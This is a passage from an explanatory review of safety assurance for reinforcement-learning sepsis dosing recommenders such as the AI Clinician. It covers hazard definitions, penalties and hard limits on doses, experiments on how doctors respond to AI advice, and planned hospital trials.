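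In one example, a simulated delivery vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of trials and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. It passed in ordinary trials, with 60.8% success and an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. When it started close to an obstacle, it failed both requirements, with 57.6% success and 23.5 steps. A sepsis recommender could likewise perform well on average but give bad advice for the patients closest to danger, so developers need to test it separately on those patients.

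### Four hazards for the AI Clinician

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used expert opinion and the literature to define four choices they considered plainly dangerous. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

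| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe choice | Decision points with such a patient | Clinicians' unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Low pressure left untreated | MAP below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B. Too much vasopressor | MAP above 95 | More than 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| C. Low volume left untreated | MAP of 55 or less and CVP of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
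| D. Too much fluid | MAP of 75 or more, CVP of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid per hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The team then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for every recorded decision that met one of these definitions. They chose 30 by trial and error, as the amount needed to change the program's behaviour. Across all 984,269 decision points, the totals were as follows:

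| Who chose the dose | Unsafe choices | Share of all decisions | Change from clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% | −6.6% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% | −11.9% |

A single decision can fall under two hazards, so the clinicians' figures in the first table may not add up to their total in the second.

The original program made significantly fewer unsafe choices than clinicians for hazards A, B and D, and this held across a range of blood pressure thresholds. The difference for hazard C was not significant. The statistical test treated every decision as independent, although each patient contributed many consecutive decisions, so the differences are less certain than the test implies.

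### What the counts leave out

The definition classed 53.7% of clinicians' decisions at a MAP below 55 as unsafe. Festor and colleagues found evidence that this was because it includes many reasonable decisions, not because intensive care doctors routinely neglect dangerously low blood pressure. For hazard A, the patients who received the "unsafe" treatment tended to have lower SOFA scores and lower lactate, and they were less often sedated. Their doctors may have tolerated a low pressure because the patients were otherwise fairly well.

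Other patients may have been dying, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the data still included some whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, which would inflate the clinicians' count of unsafe choices. Doctors also sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately, for example when arteries in the brain narrow after a bleed, which can count as hazard B. But some of the unsafe choices were probably real mistakes. Very sick patients were more likely to be on the maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure, perhaps because nobody had reduced it as they improved.

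A program could also easily treat patients badly while avoiding all four hazards as defined. If it gave every patient a small dose of vasopressor and a little fluid, it would make no unsafe choices in 984,269 decisions, because hazards A and C apply only when treatment is withheld, and hazards B and D apply only at the maximum dose. It would still undertreat patients in severe shock and give vasopressors to people who did not need them. The retrained AI Clinician moved somewhat in this direction, recommending low-dose vasopressor more often than the original had. That may have been an improvement for patients with untreated low blood pressure, but the count of unsafe choices does not measure whether it was.

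The penalties targeted the same four hazards that the team then counted, so a reduction was to be expected. It may be smaller in new patients, because the totals come from the training data. The records also show only situations that arose under doctors' treatment. If the program had chosen every dose, patients would have reached different states, with more or fewer opportunities for dangerous advice. Festor and colleagues did not estimate whether patients fared worse after the choices they called unsafe, and they describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient.

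They also conclude that the penalties improved safety without substantially reducing performance, citing an estimated policy value of 99.5 for the original program and 90 for the retrained one, compared with 0 for clinicians. But the 90 includes deductions for unsafe choices and the 99.5 does not, so the comparison doesn't show whether expected survival rose, fell or stayed the same. The team would have to score both programs on survival alone to find out.

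The values of 0 for the clinicians and 99.5 for the original program are hard to believe. On the 2018 version's reward scale, 0 would mean that about half the clinicians' patients died, compared with fewer than a quarter in the developers' earlier data, and 99.5 would mean that almost all patients would survive under the original program.

### Sudden changes in vasopressor dose

Norepinephrine has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so changing the dose affects the patient almost immediately. Cutting the dose sharply can make blood pressure collapse, and raising it sharply can push blood pressure dangerously high or disturb the heart's rhythm. Doctors therefore usually adjust the dose gradually.

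A recommender that uses only the patient's present state can change its recommended dose abruptly. Suppose that, for a woman with pneumonia, no vasopressor and a high dose have almost equal Q-values. A slight change in her lactate could reverse their order and switch the advice from one extreme to the other. The reward depends on her condition and survival, so it includes no penalty for the switch itself.

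Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, counted the patients whose vasopressor dose jumped between zero and the highest of five levels in a single step. They used the Boston database to rebuild an earlier neural-network recommender that members of the AI Clinician team had developed. The typical doses at the five levels were 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kg per minute.

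They then made two changes. They added the relative change from the previous dose to the description of the patient, and they added a penalty to the *loss*, the error that training tries to minimise:

penalty = λ × max(|new dose − previous dose| − 0.75, 0)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Changes of up to 0.75 cost nothing, while a jump between zero and 0.786 costs 0.036λ. These were the results for 2,160 test patients:

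| Policy | Patients with a sudden change | Share of time on vasopressors | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 57 (2.6%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| Original program | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
| Modified program | 170 (7.9%) | 24% | 8.07 |

The follow-up in 2021 gives 60 patients for the clinicians instead of 57, but the same figures for the two programs.

The modifications cut the number of affected patients by 77.5%, a far larger reduction than Festor and colleagues achieved with their penalties, but the modified program still made sudden changes in about three times as many patients as doctors did. Jia and colleagues judge that this meets their requirement for sudden changes to be "close to clinician practice". They had not specified how close, so almost any improvement could have passed. Under the AMLAS guidance, criteria for acceptable risk should be explicit, and a numerical limit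 set in advance would have made the requirement testable.

The count also misses some large jumps. A change from the second level (0.04) to the top one (0.786) is a nearly twentyfold increase, but the difference of 0.746 falls just below the threshold. Some of the improvement could therefore come from jumps that became only slightly smaller.

Jia and colleagues made both modifications at once, so it is unclear which one helped. The penalty as written may have had little effect. It depends on which dose has the highest Q-value, and a tiny adjustment to the network almost never changes that. Neural networks learn from the effects of such adjustments, so a penalty that does not respond to them cannot guide training. Unless the team's code handled this differently, the added information about dose changes probably accounts for most of the improvement.

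Making the program safer also reduced its estimated advantage over clinicians, from 3.74 points to 0.91. These estimates come from a model of patients' transitions, a method that gave far too optimistic results in Gottesman and colleagues' tests, so the lost advantage may never have been real. But developers who trust the estimated benefit should also accept the estimated reduction.

### Penalties, hard limits and declining to advise

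Penalties discourage bad advice but do not forbid it, because a large enough expected reward can outweigh them. The 30-point penalty removed only 1,150 of the original AI Clinician's 20,079 unsafe choices. A program that sorts patients into groups also cannot always apply a penalty precisely. If one group contains patients with a MAP of 53 and others with a MAP of 58, the program recommends the same dose for all of them, although hazard A applies only to those with a MAP of 53.

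Developers can instead cap the expected total of unsafe events during training, a method that Imrie and colleagues also describe. Because this cap applies to an average, it still allows violations in individual patients.

With a hard limit, software checks each recommendation before a doctor sees it and blocks any that break a fixed rule. University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a blog post by Festor and Komorowski, explains that the safety analysis had identified the lack of such rules as a potential hazard, because nothing stopped the AI Clinician from giving obviously dangerous advice. The team responded with penalties, which still did not block such advice. A hard limit at 0.75 would have reduced the number of patients affected by the modified program's sudden dose changes from 170 to zero.

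Deciding what to recommend in place of an unsafe action is difficult. Imrie and colleagues suggest a predefined safe action, which is feasible for a vehicle that can stop, but no dose is safe for every patient with sepsis. A limit on dose increases could delay rescue for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing, and doctors made such large increases in 57 patients. Withholding the recommendation and showing the doctor which limit it crossed would usually be safer.

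Developers should also include the limit in training. Otherwise, Q-values are calculated as if the program could choose freely at every later step. The program may then recommend a low dose now because that dose's Q-value depends on a large increase later, which the limit will prevent.

Hard limits cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. Festor and colleagues list several that are not among their four hazards, such as giving rapid fluid infusions to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. To guard against unforeseen dangers, a recommender could compare each patient's measurements with its training records and decline to recommend a dose when they differ too much. The guidance by Hawkins and colleagues describes a similar safeguard in a self-driving car, which returns control to the driver when the light becomes too poor for its pedestrian detector.

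A program can limit its advice without withholding it entirely. The program by Liu and colleagues sorts doses into three groups: those about as good as its first choice, those that are significantly worse, and those never seen in similar patients. To estimate its confidence, the team trained it on 100 resampled versions of the data. With 99% confidence, it rated 69.9% of doctors' actual choices as worse than its own. A fault in the program is a more likely explanation than doctors being wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

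Resampling shows whether the estimates depend on a few patients but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, cannot reveal a bias that affects the whole dataset. Like the AI Clinician, the program assigns every patient to the nearest group, however poor the match, so it can report high confidence for a patient who fits no group well. It therefore still needs a separate check of how well each patient fits the assigned group.

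A program that withholds recommendations whenever its uncertainty is high would often provide none when doctors most need help. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, the model's uncertainty rose as patients approached death and fell as survivors approached discharge. Deaths were less common in the data, and patients deteriorated in many different ways.

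That program never withholds a recommendation. It combines its own ranking of doses with a prediction of what doctors would do, and ranks doses lower when their effects are uncertain. Users can set how much weight usual practice gets. But usual practice can also be a poor guide for the sickest patients. Doctors gave vasopressors in only about 40% of the states close to death, and the figure fell sharply in the last ten hours, probably in part because families and doctors had agreed to stop treatment. Giving more weight to usual practice could therefore produce the toxic mimicry that Ren and Liao describe.

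These methods work best in combination. Penalties can make dangerous advice rarer, hard limits can block the known dangers that remain, and a check for patients unlike those in the training data can catch some dangers that nobody anticipated. None of them corrects a dose that is moderately wrong for an ordinary patient, and experiments have to test whether doctors would notice the error.

### Revising the safety case during use

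A safety case written before installation relies on predictions about how the software will behave and how staff will use it. Jia and colleagues argue that developers should keep revising the safety case as they learn how the model behaves and as clinical practice changes. Hawkins and colleagues want the installed system to monitor whether its main assumptions still hold, and they want a plan for when they do not. They also ask for a log of erroneous outputs. For reinforcement learning, Imrie and colleagues say the log should record sequences of states, since a single entry may not show how a patient got into danger.

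NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adds a requirement to deal with data drift, a growing difference between current patients and those in the training data. It also asks manufacturers and hospitals to agree in advance who will monitor the model and who will manage changes to it. Manufacturers understand the software but are not always on site, while hospital staff see it in use every day. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), a report on a pilot programme by the UK medicines and devices regulator, also supports a more dynamic approach covering a product's whole life.

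Jia and colleagues suggest checking whether sepsis mortality changes once the software is in use. Mortality is worth recording, but it would reveal problems slowly, because detecting a difference of a few percentage points takes thousands of patients, as the planned size of CLOVERS shows. A hospital comparing deaths before and after installation would also have to rule out every other change in its care. Staff can monitor hazards more quickly by counting sudden dose changes, blocked recommendations and unfamiliar patients from the first day, and can investigate a rise before any effect on mortality is detectable.

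The limits also need review. A safety case that treated every MAP below 65 mmHg as a hazard would now conflict with the 2026 guideline's lower target for older patients. The developers would have to change the threshold, test the software again and update the argument.

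## Experiments with doctors who receive recommendations

Developers of treatment recommenders generally leave the final decision to a doctor, who is then the last safeguard against a bad dose. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, can lead doctors to prescribe bad doses that the software recommends. Doctors may also reject good recommendations that they would not have thought of themselves, and then the software does not help the patient. Researchers have studied both problems by giving doctors recommendations for simulated patients, or for real patients from old records, and recording what they prescribed.

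### How far advice moves a dose

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues showed 86 intensive care doctors real recommendations from the AI Clinician. Each doctor read 16 patients' records on a computer, the first four as practice, and chose fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour. Some records had nothing added. Others included the range of doses that doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's doses, or those doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw different versions of the same patient's record, so the team could compare their prescriptions.

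On average, the extra information moved doses this far from those that doctors chose with the record alone:

| Extra information | Fluid (mL per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.87) | 0.04 (p = 0.20) |
| AI Clinician's doses | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI Clinician's doses with an explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

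The AI Clinician's doses influenced doctors, but the effect was probably smaller than these averages. They count a change in either direction as positive, so random differences between groups of doctors increase them. Seeing other doctors' doses apparently changed fluid doses by 70 mL per hour, but this change was not statistically significant.

Doctors' prescriptions became more alike when the suggested dose was lower than their usual choice, but more varied when it was higher, presumably because some doctors followed the suggestion and others did not. Doctors' enthusiasm for AI did not predict how closely they followed the advice, and years of experience made almost no difference.

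The team did not grade the recommended doses as good or bad, so the experiment measures the recommendations' influence on doctors but not whether patients would have been better off.

### Advice that is plainly dangerous

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave doctors some deliberately wrong advice. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each saw six patients in a simulation suite with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, they made an assessment, chose doses for the next hour, saw the advice and could then change the doses. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

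The researchers invented all the recommendations. Each doctor received four safe ones and two unsafe ones, which advised extreme over- or underdosing of the kind described in the group's earlier hazard definitions. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient who had high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves.

Across the 228 cases, doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%), so about 13 of the 76 would have gone ahead. Including doctors who did not stop the advice but asked for a second opinion, usually from someone senior, raises the figure to 92% (86% to 98%) and leaves about six unsafe recommendations unchallenged.

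The paper's abstract presents the 92% as rejections, but that figure includes requests for a second opinion, and the study did not observe their outcomes. Some of those requests may have had little to do with the advice. Doctors had asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation, compared with 57% after an unsafe one and 36% after a safe one. The 83% measures how effective the doctor's own review was, while the 92% is the better estimate for a unit where a senior colleague is always available and always right.

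Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. These decisions were not necessarily mistakes, because "safe" only meant that the dose was not extreme, and doctors' own first choices for the same patient varied widely. But stopping safe recommendations would reduce any benefit from the software. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and doctors responded as they did in the simulation, then out of 10,000 recommendations they would stop 83 of the 100 unsafe ones and 2,871 of the 9,900 safe ones. Safe recommendations would make up 97% of those they stopped.

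Junior doctors stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations than senior doctors, a difference that chance could explain, but asked for a second opinion much more often (70% of the time, compared with 28%). In one of each doctor's unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it. That is too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that a colleague, as well as the recommendation on the screen, can lead a doctor to accept unsafe advice.

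Stopping a recommendation did not mean that it had no effect. The team also measured influence on the doctors' own prescriptions:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

Influence is 0 if the doctor ignored the advice and 1 if the doctor adopted it completely. It did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Doctors shifted vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, mostly because the unsafe doses were much further from the doctors' initial doses. A shift of 0.08 is as wide as the AI Clinician's lowest band of vasopressor doses. Doctors shifted fluid doses less after unsafe advice (40 mL per hour) than after safe advice (80 mL per hour). The doctors most swayed by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for a second opinion, which would limit the harm if the colleague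 answered in time.

### Explanations

In the experiment with 86 doctors, adding an explanation to the recommendation made no measurable difference to the doses they chose, although developers often hope that explanations will help doctors recognise bad recommendations. The explanation listed the five measurements that were closest to the average for the patient's group. A doctor could see from this list why the software put the patient in that group, but not why the dose would be right for the group. Several doctors commented that the listed measurements made little physiological sense.

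Doctors rated these explanations only about 2 out of 5. Those who called the explanations useful followed the explained advice no more closely than those who did not. A developer therefore cannot learn from a survey of doctors whether an explanation changes what they prescribe.

The simulation with 38 doctors tested four explanations at once: how much better the software rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the most important measurements, and the most influential past patients. The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for those 19. The data came from the same sessions, so they add detail to the simulation but do not replicate it.

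Doctors looked at the software's screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe (an average of 962 fixations compared with 704), and nearly all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. They did not look significantly more at the explanations, or go back to the chart and monitor to find out what was wrong. However, the average for an explanation rose from 75 to 94 fixations, and Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to detect a difference. Looking is also an imperfect measure of thinking, since a doctor may need only a glance to dismiss an explanation or be persuaded by it.

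Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023) found a similar split between opinion and behaviour. They rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer records and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients. When the software listed the measurements behind its classification, clinicians rated it about 0.8 points more useful on a seven-point scale than when it gave only the recommendation. They also said it increased their confidence more, but they did not agree with it more often. All the clinicians saw the versions in the same order, so practice with the software may account for some of the higher ratings.

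Nguyen and colleagues cite a randomised experiment outside sepsis dosing in which a systematically biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Explanations also failed to fully restore accuracy there. More informative explanations might do better, but so far there is no good reason to count an explanation as a safeguard in a sepsis recommender.

### Imperfect advice in difficult cases

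Planted errors cannot show how doctors handle a real program's mistakes. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used a working recommender and first looked for the patients for whom it performed badly.

Their program is simpler than the AI Clinician. For each four-hour step, it finds the 100 most similar cases in past records, groups them by the treatment they received, and recommends the treatment whose group had the lowest in-hospital death rate. Each of the 12 possible treatments combines one of four choices about fluid (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a diuretic, which removes fluid) with no vasopressor, one, or several. The confounding described earlier could bias this comparison of death rates.

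In 6,928 patients not used in training, weighted importance sampling gave the recommendations a value 2.97 points higher than the original doctors' decisions (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). Survival earned 15 points and death cost 15, so a difference due entirely to survival would mean about ten fewer deaths per 100 patients. Such a large gain is hard to believe, and this method has produced implausible gains before. The comparison between kinds of patient is more interesting. Sivaraman and colleagues defined complex cases in four ways, counting patients who met the definition for at least a fifth of their recorded time:

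| Kind of complex case | Share of patients | Value of advice minus value of doctors' decisions | Difference from all other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems or groups of tests | 21% | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | −6.00 (−9.73 to −1.42) |
| Plausible treatments that differ widely | 40% | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | −4.83 (−8.11 to −1.29) |
| At least four plausible treatments | 16% | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | −4.78 (−8.56 to 0.82) |
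| SOFA score of 10 or more | 26% | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | −0.14 (−4.26 to 3.19) |

The advice's advantage over the doctors shrank significantly more in patients with many abnormal results and in those with widely differing options. It was not clearly worse than the doctors in either group, since both intervals in the third column include zero. Severity alone made no difference. The program seems to perform less well when the signs conflict, which is when a doctor would most want help.

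The team then recruited 228 US critical care physicians for a randomised experiment with six complex cases written from real patients' records. Each physician treated four to six of the cases, choosing among 14 to 16 plans for each, and received advice on all but one case. Some saw a single recommended treatment, some two or three options to consider, and others one to three options to avoid. Five experienced intensive care doctors, who did not see the program's output, had rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). A choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

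| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the program did alone. But unaided physicians also beat the program, at 47.1%, so they are the right baseline for judging whether the advice helped. Physicians who saw a single recommendation did about nine percentage points better than unaided physicians, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077). The only significant difference was between physicians who saw a single recommendation and those who saw options to avoid (p = 0.002).

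The evidence is weaker still in Sivaraman and colleagues' preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings instead of the share of optimal choices. The odds of a better-rated decision were 1.22 times as high with a single recommendation as with no advice (0.89 to 1.67). The single recommendation's advantage over options to avoid remained barely significant (p = 0.049). The experiment gives some reason to prefer a single recommendation to a list of options to avoid, but little evidence that either improves doctors' decisions compared with no advice.

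The study also found some automation bias. A single recommendation raised the share of physicians who chose exactly that plan from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. When physicians saw a poor list of options to consider, the share choosing a listed plan rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. When the program warned against a good treatment, the share choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

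### How doctors adapt advice

Physicians followed poor recommendations more often but still outperformed them, which may be because some chose a plan close to the recommended one. Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the plans on a grid of fluid and vasopressor doses and measured how often physicians chose a neighbouring plan, one step from the recommendation. When the recommendation was good, that share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. When it was poor, the share rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, although that rise alone was not statistically significant. Physicians given poor advice were also much more likely to make an optimal decision if they chose a neighbouring plan than if they chose one further away.

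One of the six cases was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection. Her MAP was 61 after a litre of fluid, and she had faint crackles in her lungs, which can be a sign of too much fluid. Physicians who saw a recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely than unaided physicians to make the vasopressor conditional on her response to fluid. The program could not have recommended this, because none of its 12 plans was conditional.

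The 2023 interviews suggest why doctors make such adjustments. Sivaraman and colleagues classed 12 of the 24 clinicians as negotiators, who accepted parts of a recommendation and changed or delayed others. Seven ignored the advice throughout, three either accepted it in full or rejected it, and two always accepted at least part of it. One negotiator followed the advice to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and added some. Another did not object to the vasopressor but wanted to try fluid first.

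Clinicians often adjusted the advice because they wanted information the software lacked. Eleven mentioned checks they would do at the bedside, such as an ultrasound or raising the patient's legs, which sends blood back to the heart and shows whether more fluid is likely to help. Some also disliked the AI Clinician's dose bands. One reacted to a proposal of 75 mL of fluid over four hours with "To me that's like sprinkling water on her". Eight expected the software to follow the guidelines, and some of these lost confidence when it advised a vasopressor before fluid. A program designed to improve on usual practice will often provoke this reaction, whether its advice is right or wrong.

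Advice can also influence doctors by bringing an option to mind. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, observed six intensive care teams on their rounds and then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud about four complex cases. One patient had heart failure, and every version of the software mentioned diuretics for him in some way, though some versions gave no recommendation. Of the 19 doctors who saw a mention, 12 considered giving a diuretic and nine of those decided to give one. Only one of the six doctors without the software considered it. Mentioning a treatment may be enough to make a doctor consider it, whether the treatment is good or bad.

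Seven physicians in the later experiment described a similar effect, writing that the advice had made them think harder about the case or reassess it. Five of the seven had seen a single recommendation. Physicians who saw several options complained of confusion more often. These comments come from only a few people, but they fit the theory that a simple, debatable suggestion prompts a doctor to look at the patient again, while a longer list diverts attention to the software.

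Whether doctors can correct a bad recommendation by adapting it depends on how wrong it is. In these cases, a good plan was often one step on the grid from the poor one, so doctors who moved part of the way towards the advice could still choose a good plan. If the best plan had been on the other side of the grid, the same habit would have made their decisions worse. The study had 228 physicians but only six patients. The 31.8% figure means that the program's single recommendation was optimal for about two of those patients, and the results could be quite different with another six.

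### Why the results differ

Doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations in the simulation, but doctors in the vignette experiment chose an optimal plan only about half the time. The two results are compatible because rejecting a dangerous dose is easier than finding the best one. In the vignette experiment, a doctor who rejects a poor recommendation but then chooses a mediocre plan still counts as a failure.

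Both standards also depend on opinion, and neither shows what would have happened to a patient. "Unsafe" meant a dose that most specialists would consider inappropriate, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that such a cautious definition could make doctors look better at stopping bad advice than they are. "Optimal" meant the plan that five specialists scored highest for a patient. Their first ratings differed by more than three points on the seven-point scale for 28 of the 88 plans, and they settled these differences by discussion. For some patients, the highest-scoring plan received only a 5. Results were similar when the team also accepted any plan that scored at least 6, so the exact cut-off matters less than the reliance on a panel.

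Errors that are harder to see are probably more dangerous. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. A wrong mammogram category can look reasonable, unlike a huge vasopressor dose for someone with high blood pressure. A sepsis recommender's everyday errors, such as half a litre too much fluid for an ordinary patient, may be more like the mammogram errors.

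The doctors in the simulation also had reason to be wary, because the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the software prospectively, and because a third of the advice they received was extreme. They might check less carefully if nearly all the recommendations were sensible. The experiments with real recommendations avoid this artificial mix, but Nagendran and colleagues did not judge the quality of the doses, and the 2026 experiment deliberately focused on cases where the program was weak. None of these experiments measured how often doctors would catch a real recommender's errors across all its patients.

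Another planned experiment concerns a program for ventilated patients with sepsis and severe lung failure. The protocol, *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025), describes a "Clinician Turing Test", in which clinicians try to tell the program's recommendations from other clinicians' decisions. If they cannot, that would suggest the program's advice is not bizarre, but it would not show that the advice is correct. An error that looks like a colleague's decision could be especially hard to catch.

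### Night shifts and months of use

The doctors in these experiments all had time to think. Festor and colleagues allowed about seven minutes per patient and imposed no deadline. Physicians in the 2026 experiment took a median of 106 seconds to decide on a written case, with no other patients to look after. A doctor on a night shift may have several deteriorating patients while the senior colleague is at home asleep. Tiredness and interruptions could make doctors accept advice without checking it, or ignore the software altogether. We can't predict from these experiments which would happen more often.

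The experiments also tested one decision per patient. At the bedside, a doctor can give some fluid, watch the response and correct a mistake an hour later, so doctors' review of recommendations might work better in practice than in these experiments. But a doctor who would have stopped one extreme dose might accept a series of slightly excessive doses, each reasonable by itself. Doctors also often set a blood pressure target and leave the nurse to adjust the vasopressor. The experiments measured only the decisions of doctors and other prescribers, so it is unknown whether nurses would stop a bad recommendation.

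The longest sessions lasted about an hour, too short for habits to form. In the mammogram experiment, ten correct suggestions were enough to establish the software's credibility, and a recommender in daily use might give hundreds of acceptable doses before a harmful one. Long use could also make doctors worse at choosing a dose unaided, which would weaken their review of the recommendations just as they came to rely on the software. Alternatively, they might learn where the software tends to go wrong and become better at correcting it.

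Clinicians' stated caution about AI offers limited reassurance. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians. Three-quarters said they would trust AI recommendations for stable patients, but only 44% for critically ill ones, and 79% agreed that over-reliance could harm patients. Their answers concerned hypothetical software, and in the experiment with 86 doctors, attitudes to AI did not predict how closely they followed its recommendations.

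The doctors in the simulation had to choose their own doses before they saw the software's. This gave them something to compare the advice with, which may have protected them from following bad recommendations. Hospitals could require the same step. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this kind of independent first assessment, along with training in which some of the recommendations are deliberately wrong. An independent assessment would add time to every decision, and doctors who have already chosen a dose may be slower to accept a better one.

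## Tests in working hospitals

Nobody has yet shown that a sepsis treatment recommender helps patients in a working hospital. The AI Clinician has probably come closest to routine use, with two studies planned in London intensive care units, but neither appears to have published results. Hospitals have much more experience with sepsis alerts, and some of the problems with alerts would affect recommenders too.

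### The AI Clinician in London

Imperial College London designed its first study, XP1, to run the AI Clinician in *silent mode* (also called shadow mode), where the software processes live patient data but the staff treating the patient don't see its output. The study's trial registry entry, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, describes a plan for off-duty intensive care doctors to review the software's recommendations on records with identifying details replaced by codes. Since the recommendations could not affect anyone's care, the study did not need patients' consent.

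A UK ethics committee approved the study in January 2022. The study's official summary, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1*, also describes a second stage in which clinicians would see the recommendations. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* sets out the plan for the second study, in which dedicated bedside computers show doctors the recommended doses in real time while patients are still under treatment.

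| | XP1 | XP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the advice | Off-duty intensive care doctors | Senior doctors at the bedside |
| Where | Two NHS trusts (public hospital groups) | Four intensive care units in two NHS trusts |
| Planned size | 15 patients | 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients |
| Purpose | Compare recommended doses with actual ones | Find out whether the software can run in real time |
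| Status in the registry | Enrolling | Unknown |

XP2 has no control group, so it could not show whether the advice improved survival. Its stated purpose is to prepare for a large randomised trial. Imperial College London planned to run XP2 from February to June 2023, but the registry entry has not changed since the planned start date. XP1 does seem to have taken place, because the XP2 entry describes in the past tense how it let the team connect to live records and check the software's safety in current UK patients. The entry gives no figures.

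*AI partnership with California children's hospital set to transform patient care*, an Imperial news article by Sykes, mentions software "trialled in London hospitals". The sentence covers both sepsis treatment and a related program for ventilators, so it is unclear which one the hospitals tried. The article gives no results, but it quotes Aldo Faisal, one of the AI Clinician's developers, calling international trials at several centres the gold standard.

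XP2 also leaves out nurses, a significant omission because they make many of the adjustments to vasopressor doses. The team intends to study them later. Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, interviewed a small group of doctors and nurses at three London hospitals and discussed a real patient, a 45-year-old woman, with them. Seven hours into treatment, her MAP was 99 mm Hg, far above the usual target of 65. Her doctors were giving a vasopressor dose of 0.20, while the AI Clinician recommended 0.07 and nearly twice as much fluid as she was getting.

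The nurses questioned this advice. One did not see why the software recommended continuing any vasopressor once blood pressure was above target. Another objected to giving more fluid to a patient who was producing little urine, because it might overload her. These are a few people's objections to one case, but they suggest that nurses might resist carrying out a recommendation that a doctor has accepted.

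### No randomised trial of a learned dosing policy

As of December 2026, there appears to be no randomised trial, completed or registered, of a learned policy for fluid or vasopressor doses in sepsis. Nguyen and colleagues call the lack of such trials a major barrier to clinical use. Prospective tests of any kind are rare for reinforcement learning in healthcare. Frost and colleagues found only three among the 50 studies they reviewed.

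The OVISS researchers plan to use their vasopressin rule in real hospitals, according to HospiMedica, but no trial of it seems to be registered. OVISS itself analysed only past records, although *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly describes it as a prospective study in working intensive care units. The Bottom Line favours a bedside evaluation with a human checking the advice, but expects the rule to be hard to test because the effect of starting vasopressin depends on what doctors do with fluids and norepinephrine in the same hour.

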